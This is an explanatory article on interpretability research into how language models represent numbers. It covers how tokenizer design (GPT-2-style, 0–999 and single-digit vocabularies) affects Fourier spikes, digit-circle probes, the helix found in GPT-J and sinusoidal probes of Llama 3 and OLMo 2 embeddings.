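# How tokenizers affect the geometry of number representations in language models

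## How models split numbers into tokens, and how circles and helices are measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Internally it works with vectors, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Interpretability researchers study how these vectors are arranged. In many models, the vectors for 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on form an unusually tidy pattern of circles or a helix, a curve that winds around an axis while moving along it.

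Where such a shape can form depends on the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces before the model processes it. Some tokenizers keep 347 as one piece, while others split it into 3, 4 and 7. A model that receives 347 as one piece has a vector for it before computing anything, but a model that receives three digits would have to compute a vector for the whole number, and may not do so. A test of number geometry that makes sense for one model can therefore be meaningless for another.

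A token is one such piece, and a model's vocabulary is the fixed list of all its tokens. A token's place in that list has no numerical meaning. In Llama 3, a family of models that Meta released in 2024, the token 9 is entry 24 and the token 10 is entry 605, according to Cacioli (2026) in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*. The model uses the entry only to look up the token's embedding, the learned vector with which the token enters the model, in an embedding table that has one row per token. The token 42 has a single vector, as Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, so its embedding is the same in a recipe and in a tax return.

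After the lookup, a stack of layers changes the vector step by step. The vector that the model holds at one token position after a given layer is a hidden state. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the update at position $i$ in layer $l$ as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}.$$

Here $a$ is the output of attention, which draws on the hidden states at position $i$ and all earlier positions, and $m$ is the output of a small network that works on position $i$ alone. A hidden state therefore has no information from later tokens. If the tokenizer splits 347 into 3, 4 and 7, the hidden state at the 4 can carry information about 34 but not about the 7 that follows. The whole number is first available at the 7.

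Researchers study what a vector encodes by fitting a probe, a simple and usually linear function that predicts some property of the number from its vector. They then test the probe on numbers left out of the fitting. Kadlčík and colleagues warn that a probe should be simple and compared with a baseline, because a flexible enough function can find patterns in noise. Their own probes scored zero on random vectors and on embeddings in shuffled order. When each number has only one embedding, a probe that must identify 42 in the test has had no example of 42 to learn from. A probe that predicts only the last digit can still learn from 2, 12 and 22, which end in the same digit.

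### Three ways to split a number

Most vocabularies come from byte pair encoding, which Singh and Strouse (2024) describe in *Tokenization counts*. The procedure starts with single characters as tokens. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large sample of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, merges it throughout the sample, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. The tokenizer then splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order. The procedure treats digits the same way as letters, so a string of digits gets a token if it is frequent enough, and 710 may have one while 711 does not. In the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-3, Singh and Strouse found a token for nearly every multiple of 10, but otherwise no clear pattern in which numbers lacked one.

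GPT-J and Pythia, two open models that interpretability researchers often use, have vocabularies similar to that of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. All three models represent small numbers as single tokens. Kantamneni and Tegmark give the single-token range as 0 to 361 for GPT-J and 0 to 557 for Pythia-6.9B. For GPT-2, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives 520 as the largest single-token number, while *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 819 numbers below 1,000 have their own token. These figures seem incompatible, but they can both be right if 520 is where the unbroken run ends and the remaining single-token numbers are scattered above it. In these vocabularies, 347 at the start of a line and 347 after a space can be two separate entries, and the GPT-J range applies to numbers with the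 space.

A 0–999 tokenizer has one token for every number from 0 to 999. It splits longer numbers into chunks of three digits, starting from the left, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45. Singh and Strouse describe this scheme for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose vocabulary has a token for every string of one, two or three digits. There are 1,110 such strings, because 7, 07 and 007 count separately. The strings with leading zeros are needed for numbers like 100007, which splits into 100 and 007.

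A single-digit tokenizer gives every digit its own token and never merges digits, however often they occur together.

| Tokenizer | 47 | 347 | 12345 | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style vocabulary | 47 | 347 | depends on the merges, for example 123 · 45 or 12 · 345 | GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-J, Pythia, the first OLMo |
| 0–999 tokenizer | 47 | 347 | 123 · 45 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, gpt-oss, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Phi 4 |
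| Single-digit tokenizer | 4 · 7 | 3 · 4 · 7 | 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 · 5 | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 |

Llama appears in two rows of this table because its tokenizer changed between versions. Llama 1 and 2 use one token per digit, while Llama 3 has one token for every number from 0 to 999. When Dietz and Klakow (2025) attached a calculator module to Llama 3.1 in *IGC*, the multi-digit tokens made it harder for the model to work out which place each digit occupied. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) make the same distinction between early and newer Llama versions in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*. Fu and colleagues counted all 1,000 number tokens in Llama 3, so Cacioli's description of merged tokens for "common multi-digit numbers" can mislead by suggesting a vocabulary with gaps, like GPT-2's.

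OLMo and Phi, like Llama, have changed how they tokenize numbers between versions. The first OLMo, an open model from 2024, had a plain byte-pair vocabulary, while OLMo 2 has a token for each number up to 999. Microsoft's Phi 3.5 splits numbers into digits, but Phi 4 does not. Identifying a model's tokenizer therefore requires the version as well as the family name.

When a tokenizer chunks digits from left to right, a token's place value depends on the length of the number. The token 123 stands for 123 tens in 1234, 123 hundreds in 12345 and 123 thousands in 123456, but its embedding is the same each time. The number of digits in the last token also changes, from one in 1234 to two in 12345 and three in 123456. Chunking from the right would avoid this, because the last token would always hold the last three digits. Singh and Strouse forced that grouping on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by writing 8302080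 as 8,302,080, which works because no token in the vocabulary combines digits with a comma.

The tokenizer also affects what information the model receives about place value. With digit tokens, the model receives the 4 and the 7 of 47 separately and in order. A whole-number token doesn't separate the digits, and its embedding starts as an arbitrary vector. Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026) note in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* that with such a tokenizer, the model has to learn the place-value structure during training.

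### Finding a period: the Fourier transform and kappa

Suppose a model has embeddings $v(0), v(1), \dots, v(N-1)$ for the numbers from 0 to $N-1$. Put them in order of value and follow one coordinate along the row. If it rises and falls every ten numbers, it has period 10. The discrete Fourier transform measures how strongly each possible period is present, in all coordinates together. Fu and colleagues, who take the method from the earlier work of Zhou and colleagues, define it as

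$$F_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} v(n)\, e^{-2\pi i \nu n}, \qquad \nu = \frac{k}{N}, \quad k = 0, \dots, N-1.$$

The frequency $\nu$ corresponds to the period $T = 1/\nu$. The power at that frequency, $\lVert F_\nu \rVert^2$, is the sum of the transform's squared magnitudes over all coordinates. A Fourier spike at period $T$ is power visibly higher than at neighbouring frequencies. Fu and colleagues divide by the median power to make models comparable, but there is no fixed threshold for a spike.

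For example, suppose $N = 1000$ and a single coordinate is $+1$ for even numbers and $-1$ for odd ones. At $\nu = 1/2$, the exponential factor is also $+1$ for even $n$ and $-1$ for odd $n$, so every term equals 1, the sum is 1,000, and the power is $1000^2/1000 = 1000$. The terms cancel exactly at all other frequencies, so all the power is at period 2.

The transform can only test periods that fit a whole number of times into $N$. For $N = 1000$, these include 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J on a range of 360 numbers because 360 has many divisors. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 fit into 360, but 100 does not, and the nearest periods that do are 90 and 120. They say they included a period of 100 in their model of the data partly because the magnitude was large in that region of the spectrum and partly because people count in tens.

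Spikes at periods 10, 5 and 2 also need not come from three separate features. Anything that depends only on a number's last digit repeats every ten numbers, and a pattern that repeats every ten numbers can have power at periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. For example, Hong and colleagues use a digit code with ten coordinates for the tens digit and ten for the units digit. Each number gets a 1 in the coordinates that match its two digits and a 0 everywhere else. The units half of this code has equal power at every frequency that is a multiple of 1/10. It therefore has a spike at period 10, even though its ten digit values are all equally far apart and don't form a circle.

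Nor does a spike guarantee that a simple classifier can read the remainder from the vector, as Fu and colleagues prove, and so they test for that separately. They train a linear classifier with $T$ possible answers to predict $n \bmod T$, the remainder when $T$ divides $n$, and they score it on numbers that it did not train on. If it succeeds, the vectors have mod-$T$ separability. Raw accuracy would be a poor yardstick here, because guessing gets half the answers right for $T = 2$ and only a tenth for $T = 10$. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

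$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}.$$

A kappa of zero means the classifier does no better than chance, and 100 percent means it is perfect. An accuracy of 55 percent gives a kappa of 10 percent for $T = 2$ and 50 percent for $T = 10$. Kappa falls slightly below zero when a classifier happens to do worse than guessing.

The formula requires all remainders to be equally common, as they are across the full range from 0 to 999 when $T$ is 2, 5 or 10. A vocabulary with gaps can make some remainders more common than others. If all 100 multiples of ten are among GPT-2's 819 single-token numbers, a classifier for $T = 10$ that always answers "0" is right 12.2 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. This small difference would only matter for scores close to chance.

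### Digit circles and the helix

The circular probe goes back to Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, who used it for weekdays and months. They assigned each weekday a point on a circle, a seventh of a turn apart, and fitted a linear map from hidden states to those points. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, applied the idea to digits. A digit $d$ gets the point

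$$\text{circle}(d) = \left[\cos\frac{2\pi d}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{10}\right],$$

which lies at an angle of $36d$ degrees. Least squares then finds the linear map that brings the hidden states as close as possible to their points. There is a separate map for the units, the tens and the hundreds. For 347 the targets are 252 degrees for the 7, 144 for the 4 and 108 for the 3. To read a digit back, one takes the angle of the mapped vector, divides it by 36 and rounds, so that a tens angle of 137 degrees gives 3.8 and hence a 4. Levy and Geva fitted their probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200, always at the number's last token.

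A digit circle is a plane in which the ten values of one digit position lie in order around a circle. A successful probe shows that such a plane exists, but not that the vectors have a circular shape before they are projected. A probe would succeed perfectly on the digit code with a single 1 per group, even if the target placed the digits around the circle in a scrambled order. A scrambled target is therefore a useful control. Another useful check is to plot the vectors along the directions in which they vary most, since finding those directions doesn't require digit labels.

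Kantamneni and Tegmark start from the value of the whole number instead. Their model of a hidden state for the number $a$ is $h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}$, where

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

and the periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first entry is a straight line in the value. Each cosine and sine pair is a circle that the number goes around once per period. With one circle this is an ordinary helix, like a spring, and with four it is a generalized helix in which all the circles share one line. The matrix $C$ places these nine functions somewhere in the model's space. To find it, Kantamneni and Tegmark compressed the hidden states to the 100 directions of greatest variation and ran a linear regression, for the numbers from 0 to 99.

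There are strictly only eight functions, because the sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number. The "circle" of period 2 is therefore two points, one for even numbers and one for odd. Hong and colleagues leave this sine out of their version, and they add a circle of period 1,000 for numbers up to 999.

The two descriptions differ in their claims about the tens digit, but they are easy to confuse because both involve circles and tens.

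| Number | Period-100 circle | Tens-digit circle | Period-10 circle | Units-digit circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 144° | 144° | 0° | 0° |
| 49 | 176.4° | 144° | 324° | 324° |
| 50 | 180° | 180° | 0° | 0° |

On the period-100 circle, each number is 3.6 degrees past the previous one, so 49 and 50 are close together and 40 is far from both. On the tens-digit circle, 40 and 49 share a point, and 50 is 36 degrees away from it. For the units digit, the two descriptions are equivalent, because a period-10 circle and a units-digit circle both place each number at 36 degrees times its last digit.

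The usual measurements are bad at distinguishing a period-100 circle from a tens-digit circle. Suppose a tens-digit probe is fitted to vectors for the numbers from 0 to 99 that contain only the period-100 circle. The best linear map rotates the circle back by 16.2 degrees, the average angle that the units digit adds. Every number then lies within 16.2 degrees of its own tens digit. Because neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, rounding gives the right answer for all hundred numbers, so the probe is perfectly accurate even though the vectors contain no tens-digit circle. Conversely, a Fourier transform can make a tens-digit circle look like a period-100 circle. A pure tens-digit circle has about 97 percent of its power at period 100, and the largest remaining part, near period 11, is about 1 percent, which would be easy to miss in noisy data.

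The arrangement of numbers within a decade distinguishes digit circles from circles that track the whole value. If the numbers from 40 to 49 cluster at one angle, the tens digit has its own circle; if they spread evenly over about 32 degrees, the model tracks the value. The hundreds digit provides another test. A helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 places 347 and 447 at the same point on every circle, so only its linear component distinguishes them, and no linear map can turn a line into a circle. A clean hundreds-digit circle would therefore count against that helix, but not against one that also had a period of 1,000.

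### What ten embeddings cannot show

A 0–999 tokenizer provides 1,000 number embeddings, enough for ten full turns of a period-100 circle. GPT-J's unbroken run of 362 allows for three and a half turns. A single-digit tokenizer provides only ten embeddings, for the digits 0 to 9. The Fourier transform of those ten embeddings in order ($N = 10$) has periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2, so a period of 100 cannot appear, whatever Mistral 7B or Gemma 2 learned about numbers. Their embedding tables have no row for 47, for example, so they have no embedding that could sit at 47's position, 169.2 degrees around a period-100 circle.

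The linear classifier is also uninformative on a table of only ten embeddings. With 1,000 embeddings, each remainder modulo 10 has 100 examples, so a researcher can hold some back for testing. With ten, each remainder has only one example. Holding it back leaves the classifier nothing from which to learn that remainder, and training on it makes success almost certain whatever the geometry, because a linear rule in a space of thousands of dimensions can sort ten vectors into any groups. A kappa for mod-10 separability in the embeddings of a single-digit model would therefore not measure their geometry. Researchers can at most test whether the ten digits lie in order around a circle.

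When a model splits numbers into single digits, its representation of a multi-digit number has to come from hidden states at the last digit, after attention has brought in the earlier digits. This takes some layers, so Levy and Geva left the earliest ones out of their averages. It also means that a circle at the last digit in Mistral 7B is the result of a computation, while a circle in Llama 3's embedding table is made of stored vectors. Llama 3 has the same limit for numbers longer than three digits. Its embedding table has no row for 12345, so whatever shape that number has must form at the token 45.

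## GPT-2-style vocabularies: some numbers are one token, others are not

In GPT-2's vocabulary, a number has its own token if its digits occurred together often enough in the text from which OpenAI built the tokenizer. The blog post *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023) plots which of the first 10,000 whole numbers have their own token. There are 916, including every number up to 520 and every year from 1930 to 2020. How the rest are split depends on the tokenizer's merges. For example, 2249 becomes 2 and 249, 2250 becomes 22 and 50, and 2251 becomes 225 and 1.

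A researcher who wants one embedding per number can therefore only study numbers that were common in that text. These are also likely to be the numbers the model saw most often in training, so their embeddings had the most chances to form a regular shape. If they form a circle, that is only weak evidence about how the model represents a number outside this group, such as 2249.

Whether a number has its own token is also correlated with its last digit. As nostalgebraist's *bpe blues +* shows for numbers with a space in front, multiples of ten are more likely than other numbers to be a single token in ranges where most numbers are split. This is a problem for anyone looking for patterns that repeat every ten numbers.

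### Why one vocabulary gives both 361 and 819

GPT-J uses the same 50,257-entry vocabulary as GPT-2, according to its Hugging Face model card, *GPT-J 6B*. GPT-J's unbroken run of single-token numbers ends at 361, while GPT-2 has a total of 819 single-token numbers below 1,000. The figures differ partly because the total also counts single-token numbers that come after the first gap.

The rest comes from the leading space, because a number needs one token for the form with a space and another for the form without. nostalgebraist checked every number from 0 to 9999 with the space, which is how numbers usually appear in running text. The first to split is 362, into a 3 with its space and 62, which is where GPT-J's range ends. The next to split are 381 and 382, and then splits become steadily more common. In this form, 45 percent of three-digit numbers are single tokens. Adding the hundred smaller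 numbers gives about 505 single-token numbers below 1,000.

So 819 is far too high for numbers with a space, but it fits numbers without one. The blog post's plot shows 916 single-token numbers. If 91 of them are the years from 1930 to 2020, at most 825 are below 1,000.

| Form of the number | Unbroken run | Total from 0 to 999 |
|---|---|---|
| Without a leading space | 0 to 520 | 819 |
| With a leading space | 0 to 361 | about 505 |

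Both rows apply to GPT-2 and GPT-J. Pythia-6.9B has a different vocabulary of the same type, which also has an unbroken run of single-token integers, from 0 to 557.

### What gaps do to a Fourier transform

The unbroken run matters because the Fourier transform needs a vector for every number in the range. The two obvious ways to handle a missing number both cause problems.

If 362 has no vector, one option is to close the gap by moving 363 into its place. Every later number is then one position too early, which shifts a pattern of period 10 by 36 degrees and a pattern of period 2 by 180 degrees. With period 2, the numbers after the gap therefore cancel part of the contribution from the numbers before it.

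The other is to put a vector of zeros in the gap, which can create a spike that doesn't come from the embeddings. Suppose that every number from 0 to 499 has a token, that only the multiples of ten do from 500 to 999, and that every embedding is the same, with a single coordinate equal to 1. At period 10 the first 500 terms cancel and the 50 multiples of ten add up, so the power is $50^2/1000 = 2.5$. Periods 5 and 2 get the same power. The spectrum now has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 because of which numbers have tokens, even though the embeddings contain no information about digits.

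Both of the main studies of these models avoided the problem by staying inside an unbroken run.

### Fourier spikes in GPT-2-XL

Zhou and colleagues were the first to report Fourier spikes in the number embeddings of pretrained language models. They worked mainly with GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and fine-tuned it on addition questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". They kept each operand at or below 260 so that no sum would exceed 520, the largest number in the unbroken run of single-token numbers. The fine-tuned model answered 99.74 percent of the test questions correctly.

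The embedding analysis covered all 521 numbers from 0 to 520. Since 521 is prime, an ordinary Fourier transform of that length has no wave with a period of exactly 2, 5 or 10. The analysis instead used waves with periods of 520 divided by a whole number, which include all three. The spectrum had spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and the embeddings of other pretrained models had similar spikes over the same range.

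The spectrum that Zhou and colleagues show for GPT-2-XL comes from the fine-tuned model, but the addition questions probably did not cause its spikes. When they trained the same architecture from scratch on the same questions, its embeddings had no such spikes. That model reached 94.44 percent accuracy, and its wrong answers were never off by more than 2. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached only 53.95 percent from scratch, but 100 percent in all five runs when it started with frozen pretrained embeddings. Something in those embeddings clearly helps with addition, but it need not be the spikes, because pretrained embeddings also differ from random ones in other ways, such as grouping numbers by size.

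A more direct test filtered periods out of what the layers of the fine-tuned model add to its hidden states. Removing periods of about ten or less reduced accuracy to 27.08 percent, and removing the longer periods instead reduced it to 5.94 percent. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the long periods give the rough size of the answer and the short ones determine its last digit.

The numbers up to 520 are all single tokens only when written without a leading space, but most numbers in the question templates follow a space. Ordinary tokenization would encode those operands with tokens that include the space, so the published spectrum may describe different rows of the embedding table from the ones the questions use.

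Later work also weakened the conclusions that a spectrum alone can support. Fu and colleagues found the same spikes in the spectrum of how often each number token occurs in a corpus, with no model involved, and they name the 2024 paper among those that read too much into spikes. The paper's conclusion still holds for GPT-2-XL, since Fu and colleagues' linear classifiers recovered remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 from its embeddings almost perfectly.

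### The helix in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark asked what shape these periods form and whether the model uses it. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the 10,000 addition problems with operands from 0 to 99. They did most of the analysis on GPT-J, which solved 80.5 percent of the problems. They looked at hidden states after the first layer instead of embeddings, because earlier work had found that this layer does important processing of numbers.

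Over 360 numbers, the Fourier transform of these hidden states has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. When they added one more number, the spike at period 2 disappeared. The arithmetic of the range explains at least part of this. A wave of period 10 makes 36.1 turns over 361 numbers, a wave of period 5 makes 72.2, and a wave of period 2 makes 180.5, but the transform only tests whole numbers of turns. If the nearest whole number is $x$ turns away, the height of the spike shrinks by a factor of about

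$$\frac{\sin \pi x}{\pi x}.$$

The peak at period 10 keeps 98 percent of its height and the one at period 5 keeps 94 percent, but the one at period 2 keeps only 64 percent. Kantamneni and Tegmark call their Fourier analysis preliminary for this reason, but they included period 2 because later experiments showed that the model uses it.

They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Along the first of these directions, the positions of the numbers from 0 to 360 show a sharp break at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently from shorter ones. Below 100, the position rises almost in a straight line with the number.

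The tokenizer cannot be the direct cause of this break, because 99 and 100 are both single tokens and a token's entry doesn't indicate how many digits it has. GPT-J must have learned the difference from the way text uses two-digit and three-digit numbers. A direction that only tracked frequency would probably not break exactly there, because 100 is itself a very common number. Cacioli reports similar distortions at digit-count boundaries in other models.

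Because of the break, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix, with its line and four circles, only to the numbers from 0 to 99. To find out whether GPT-J uses this shape, they turned to activation patching, which works as follows for the first operand:

1. Run the model on a problem such as 15 + 93 and store the hidden state at the 15.
2. Run it on a problem with a different first number, such as 42 + 93, and note the score it gives to 108, the answer to the first problem.
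3. Run the second problem again with the stored hidden state in place of the one at the 42, and measure how much the score of 108 rises.

If the helix contains the information the model uses, the helix's approximation of the hidden state should work nearly as well as the state itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark compared it with three other approximations: the nine directions of greatest variation (PCA), the circles without the line, and a polynomial of degree nine. They averaged over 100 pairs of problems and ran the same test on five other tasks. The table shows how much the actual hidden state raises the score and what share of that rise each approximation achieves, always at the best layer. A share above 100 percent means that the approximation raised the score more than the hidden state did.

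| Task | Rise from actual state | PCA | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 74% | 86% | 82% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 83% | 95% | 88% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 96% | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 85% | 66% | 62% | 62% |
| remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 102% | 113% | 114% | 90% |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 71% | 68% | 65% | 44% |

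For addition, the helix recovers 86 percent of the full effect and PCA recovers 74 percent. This is strong evidence for the helix, because PCA uses the nine directions that best describe the hidden states. The helix also does better than PCA on numbers left out of the fitting, and a helix fitted to the numbers in random order has no effect. Removing the helix's directions from the hidden state hurts addition about as much as removing the whole state.

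The circles do nearly as well without the line, so most of the information useful for addition is periodic. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that a line is too imprecise. They fitted one to GPT-J's hidden states, and the fit was very close ($R^2 = 0.997$), but adding by position along the line solved fewer than 20 percent of the problems with small sums, while GPT-J solves more than 80 percent of them.

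"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that GPT-J adds with a "Clock" algorithm, which rotates one number's position on each circle of its helix by the other number's angle, like the hand of a clock. Attention carries the helices for the two operands to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum there, and later layers turn it into an answer. At some layers, the sum's helix fits the last token's hidden state better than PCA with 27 directions. The experiments could not isolate the step that combines the two operands, so the Clock algorithm remains a hypothesis about how the model produces the sum's helix.

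### How far the vocabulary shaped the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark chose operands below 100 so that every answer would be a single token in all three models. That choice keeps the experiment clean, but it leaves out every number that GPT-J has to assemble from parts. The helix is therefore a finding about common numbers with their own embeddings. (GPT-2 can also represent remainders of six-digit numbers, but it has to compute them from several tokens.)

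The helix doesn't depend on one particular set of number tokens. It works for both operands in the GPT-J prompt, even though they use separate vocabulary entries because the first follows a space and the second follows a plus sign.

The narrow range weakens the evidence for the period of 100 more than for any other part of the helix. A circle with this period should put 5, 105 and 205 at the same point, but the numbers from 0 to 99 go around it only once, so they cannot show whether anything repeats. Kantamneni and Tegmark left out the numbers ending in 3, fit the period-100 helix to the others, and found that the missing numbers were roughly where they should be, with 93 between 89 and 95. This shows that the numbers lie on a smooth curve, but not that the curve repeats.

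The narrow range also makes the line and the period-100 circle hard to tell apart. Over a single turn of the circle, the sine of period 100 has a correlation of −0.78 with the number itself, so the regression can partly substitute one for the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these two components point in similar directions in GPT-J, while the others are mostly at right angles. If the tokenizer had a single token for every number from 0 to 999, the range would cover ten turns and the correlation would be only −0.08.

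The neurons that matter most for addition give better evidence for the period. Their inputs vary periodically with the sum, and 100 is one of the most common periods. The sums run from 0 to 198, so they cover almost two cycles of that period and cross the break at 100. But two cycles are still few, and this evidence concerns sums the model computes, not numbers it reads.

The three tasks on which PCA beats the helix suggest that the hidden states contain something besides it. To solve x − a = 0, the model only has to repeat the number it has read. If that number is one token, the model can pass on the token's identity without using the number's digits or size. The helix approximates the hidden states with a few smooth curves, so it may lose some of that identity. If so, the gap between PCA and the helix on this task might be different in a model with one token per digit, but an experiment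 in which every number is a single token can't test this.

The choice of numbers partly explains the multiplication result. That task uses only even numbers, for which the period-2 component is constant, so the helix has seven functions that vary, while PCA has nine directions. This explanation does not apply to rounded division by 5, where the helix still does no better than the polynomial.

Llama 3.1 8B has a token for every number up to 999, so it offers an imperfect test of how gaps in the vocabulary affect the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark's results for the operands in Llama and Pythia were similar to those in GPT-J, with the helix and the circles outperforming the other approximations for most sizes of the fit. At the last token, however, the helix for the sum explains less of Llama's behaviour than of GPT-J's or Pythia's. They suspect that a different design of the small networks in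 Llama's layers allows it additional ways of adding. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) nevertheless reports base-10 addition in Llama, even for cyclic concepts.

None of this tests the effect of coverage, because the experiment uses the numbers from 0 to 99, and all three vocabularies have a single token for each of them. Llama also differs from GPT-J in architecture and training data, and it solved 98 percent of the problems. Testing the effect of fuller coverage would require fitting the helix to Llama's numbers from 0 to 999 and comparing the result with a fit to the first 362, where GPT-J has no gaps either.

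## Llama 3 and similar models: every number from 0 to 999 is one token

Llama 3's vocabulary has none of the gaps that limited the studies of GPT-2 and GPT-J, so researchers can look up an embedding for every number from 0 to 999, including rare ones. Before applying its merges, Llama 3's tokenizer splits the text using a pattern given in the documentation of PyTorch's *TikTokenTokenizer*. One part of the pattern, `\p{N}{1,3}`, matches runs of one to three digits. The pattern lets a space join the word that follows it but not a number, so 347 is the same token at the start of a line and after a space.

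The pattern permits tokens of up to three digits but doesn't guarantee that the vocabulary contains them. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenizers, includes a tokenizer that uses the same three-digit rule but learns its vocabulary with UnigramLM instead of byte pair encoding. That vocabulary contains no token with two or more digits in a row. Knowing whether a model has a token for every number from 0 to 999 therefore requires checking its vocabulary.

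Because every number from 0 to 999 is a single token, nothing in the input indicates that 347 contains a 4, is odd or comes after 346. The model can learn these facts only from how people use the numbers in text.

### Reading the exact number from an embedding

Kadlčík and colleagues tested how much of this the models learn. They studied models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, because they all have a single token for every number from 0 to 999. They trained a probe to predict the exact number from its embedding and tested it on numbers left out of its training.

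An ordinary classifier would have no rule for an unseen 347. The sinusoidal probe avoids the problem by describing every number with the same set of waves:

$$f(x) = (W_{\text{out}} S)^{\top} (W_{\text{in}} x).$$

It works as follows:

1. The fixed table $S$ has a column for each number from 0 to 999, which lists the heights of many sine and cosine waves at that number.
2. The learned matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ turns each column into a target vector with 100 coordinates.
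3. The learned matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ compresses the embedding $x$ to 100 coordinates as well.
4. The probe takes the dot product of the compressed embedding with all 1,000 targets and answers with the number whose target scores highest.

The probe uses the same two learned matrices for every number. Once they have been fitted to other numbers, the probe can use them to calculate a target for 347 from the heights of the waves at 347. A formula sets the frequencies of these waves in advance, so they aren't fitted to a particular model.

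Kadlčík and colleagues divided the 1,000 numbers into 20 parts and tested the probe on each part after training it on the other 19, so each test used about 50 numbers the probe had not seen. The probe only had to tell the training numbers apart during training, but in the test it had to choose among all 1,000, so a random guess would be right 0.1 percent of the time.

Kadlčík and colleagues compared the sinusoidal probe with three others. One fitted a straight line to the value, one fitted a line on a logarithmic scale, and one had the same structure as the sinusoidal probe but used binary digits instead of waves. The sinusoidal probe did best almost everywhere and was near-perfect on most of the models. They take this as evidence against an earlier claim that language models encode numbers linearly.

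The comparison with the binary probe supports their view better than the comparison with the straight line. A straight line identifies the right number only if it is accurate to within half a unit on a scale of 1,000. An embedding can contain a good line, as the helix in GPT-J does, and still fail that test. The binary probe also has learned matrices on both sides, so its lower accuracy suggests that the waves matter, not just the flexibility of the matrices.

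In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. The errors at 0 and 999 may not come from flaws in the embedding, because these numbers are the ends of the range and the probe has training examples on only one side of them.

To test whether the misread embeddings make the model worse at arithmetic, Kadlčík and colleagues froze the probe and adjusted those four embeddings until it read them correctly. Llama 3 1B's error rate fell from 17.6 to 13.0 percent on additions involving the four numbers, and from 8.5 to 7.7 percent on multiplications. They describe the scale of this experiment as anecdotal. A control that moved the embeddings equally far in some other direction would make the result more convincing.

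They also counted how many of each model's arithmetic errors involved a misread number. The share ranged from zero to 41 percent, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how often such numbers occur in the problems. For Llama 3 1B, we can calculate this if the misread numbers are the same four. The addition problems use operands from 1 to 499, so only 4 can occur, and it appears in 0.4 percent of the problems. It accounts for 4.61 percent of the errors, more than ten times its share of the problems. In subtraction, 4, 977 and 999 occur in 0.6 percent of the problems but only 0.39 percent of the errors. A link between a tidy embedding and correct arithmetic is therefore plausible for addition in this model and absent for subtraction.

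### The exception: OLMo 2 32B

The sinusoidal probe performed poorly on one model in the panel, OLMo 2 32B. Its number embeddings look irregular along their main directions of variation, and their Fourier transform has noticeably more power at frequencies that are weak in the other models. The model still makes almost no arithmetic mistakes.

Its tokenizer can't be the reason, because the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models have regular embeddings. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that all sizes of OLMo 2 use the same vocabulary and the same mix of pretraining data.

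| | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number embeddings | regular | regular | irregular |
| Errors in addition | 1.12% | 0.21% | 0.05% |
| Errors in subtraction | 0.36% | 0.17% | 0.37% |
| Layers | 32 | 40 | 64 |
| Coordinates per vector | 4,096 | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| Attention | standard | standard | grouped-query |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0009 | 0.0006 |
| Training tokens | 4.05 trillion | 5.6 trillion | 6.6 trillion |

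None of the differences in the table obviously explains the exception. The learning rate of the 32B model lies between those of the other two. Fu and colleagues used grouped-query attention, a variant that saves memory, in a small model whose embeddings still had the usual periods. Size alone doesn't explain the exception, because Llama 3 70B is larger and its embeddings are regular. The cause may be some combination of these factors or something about this particular training run.

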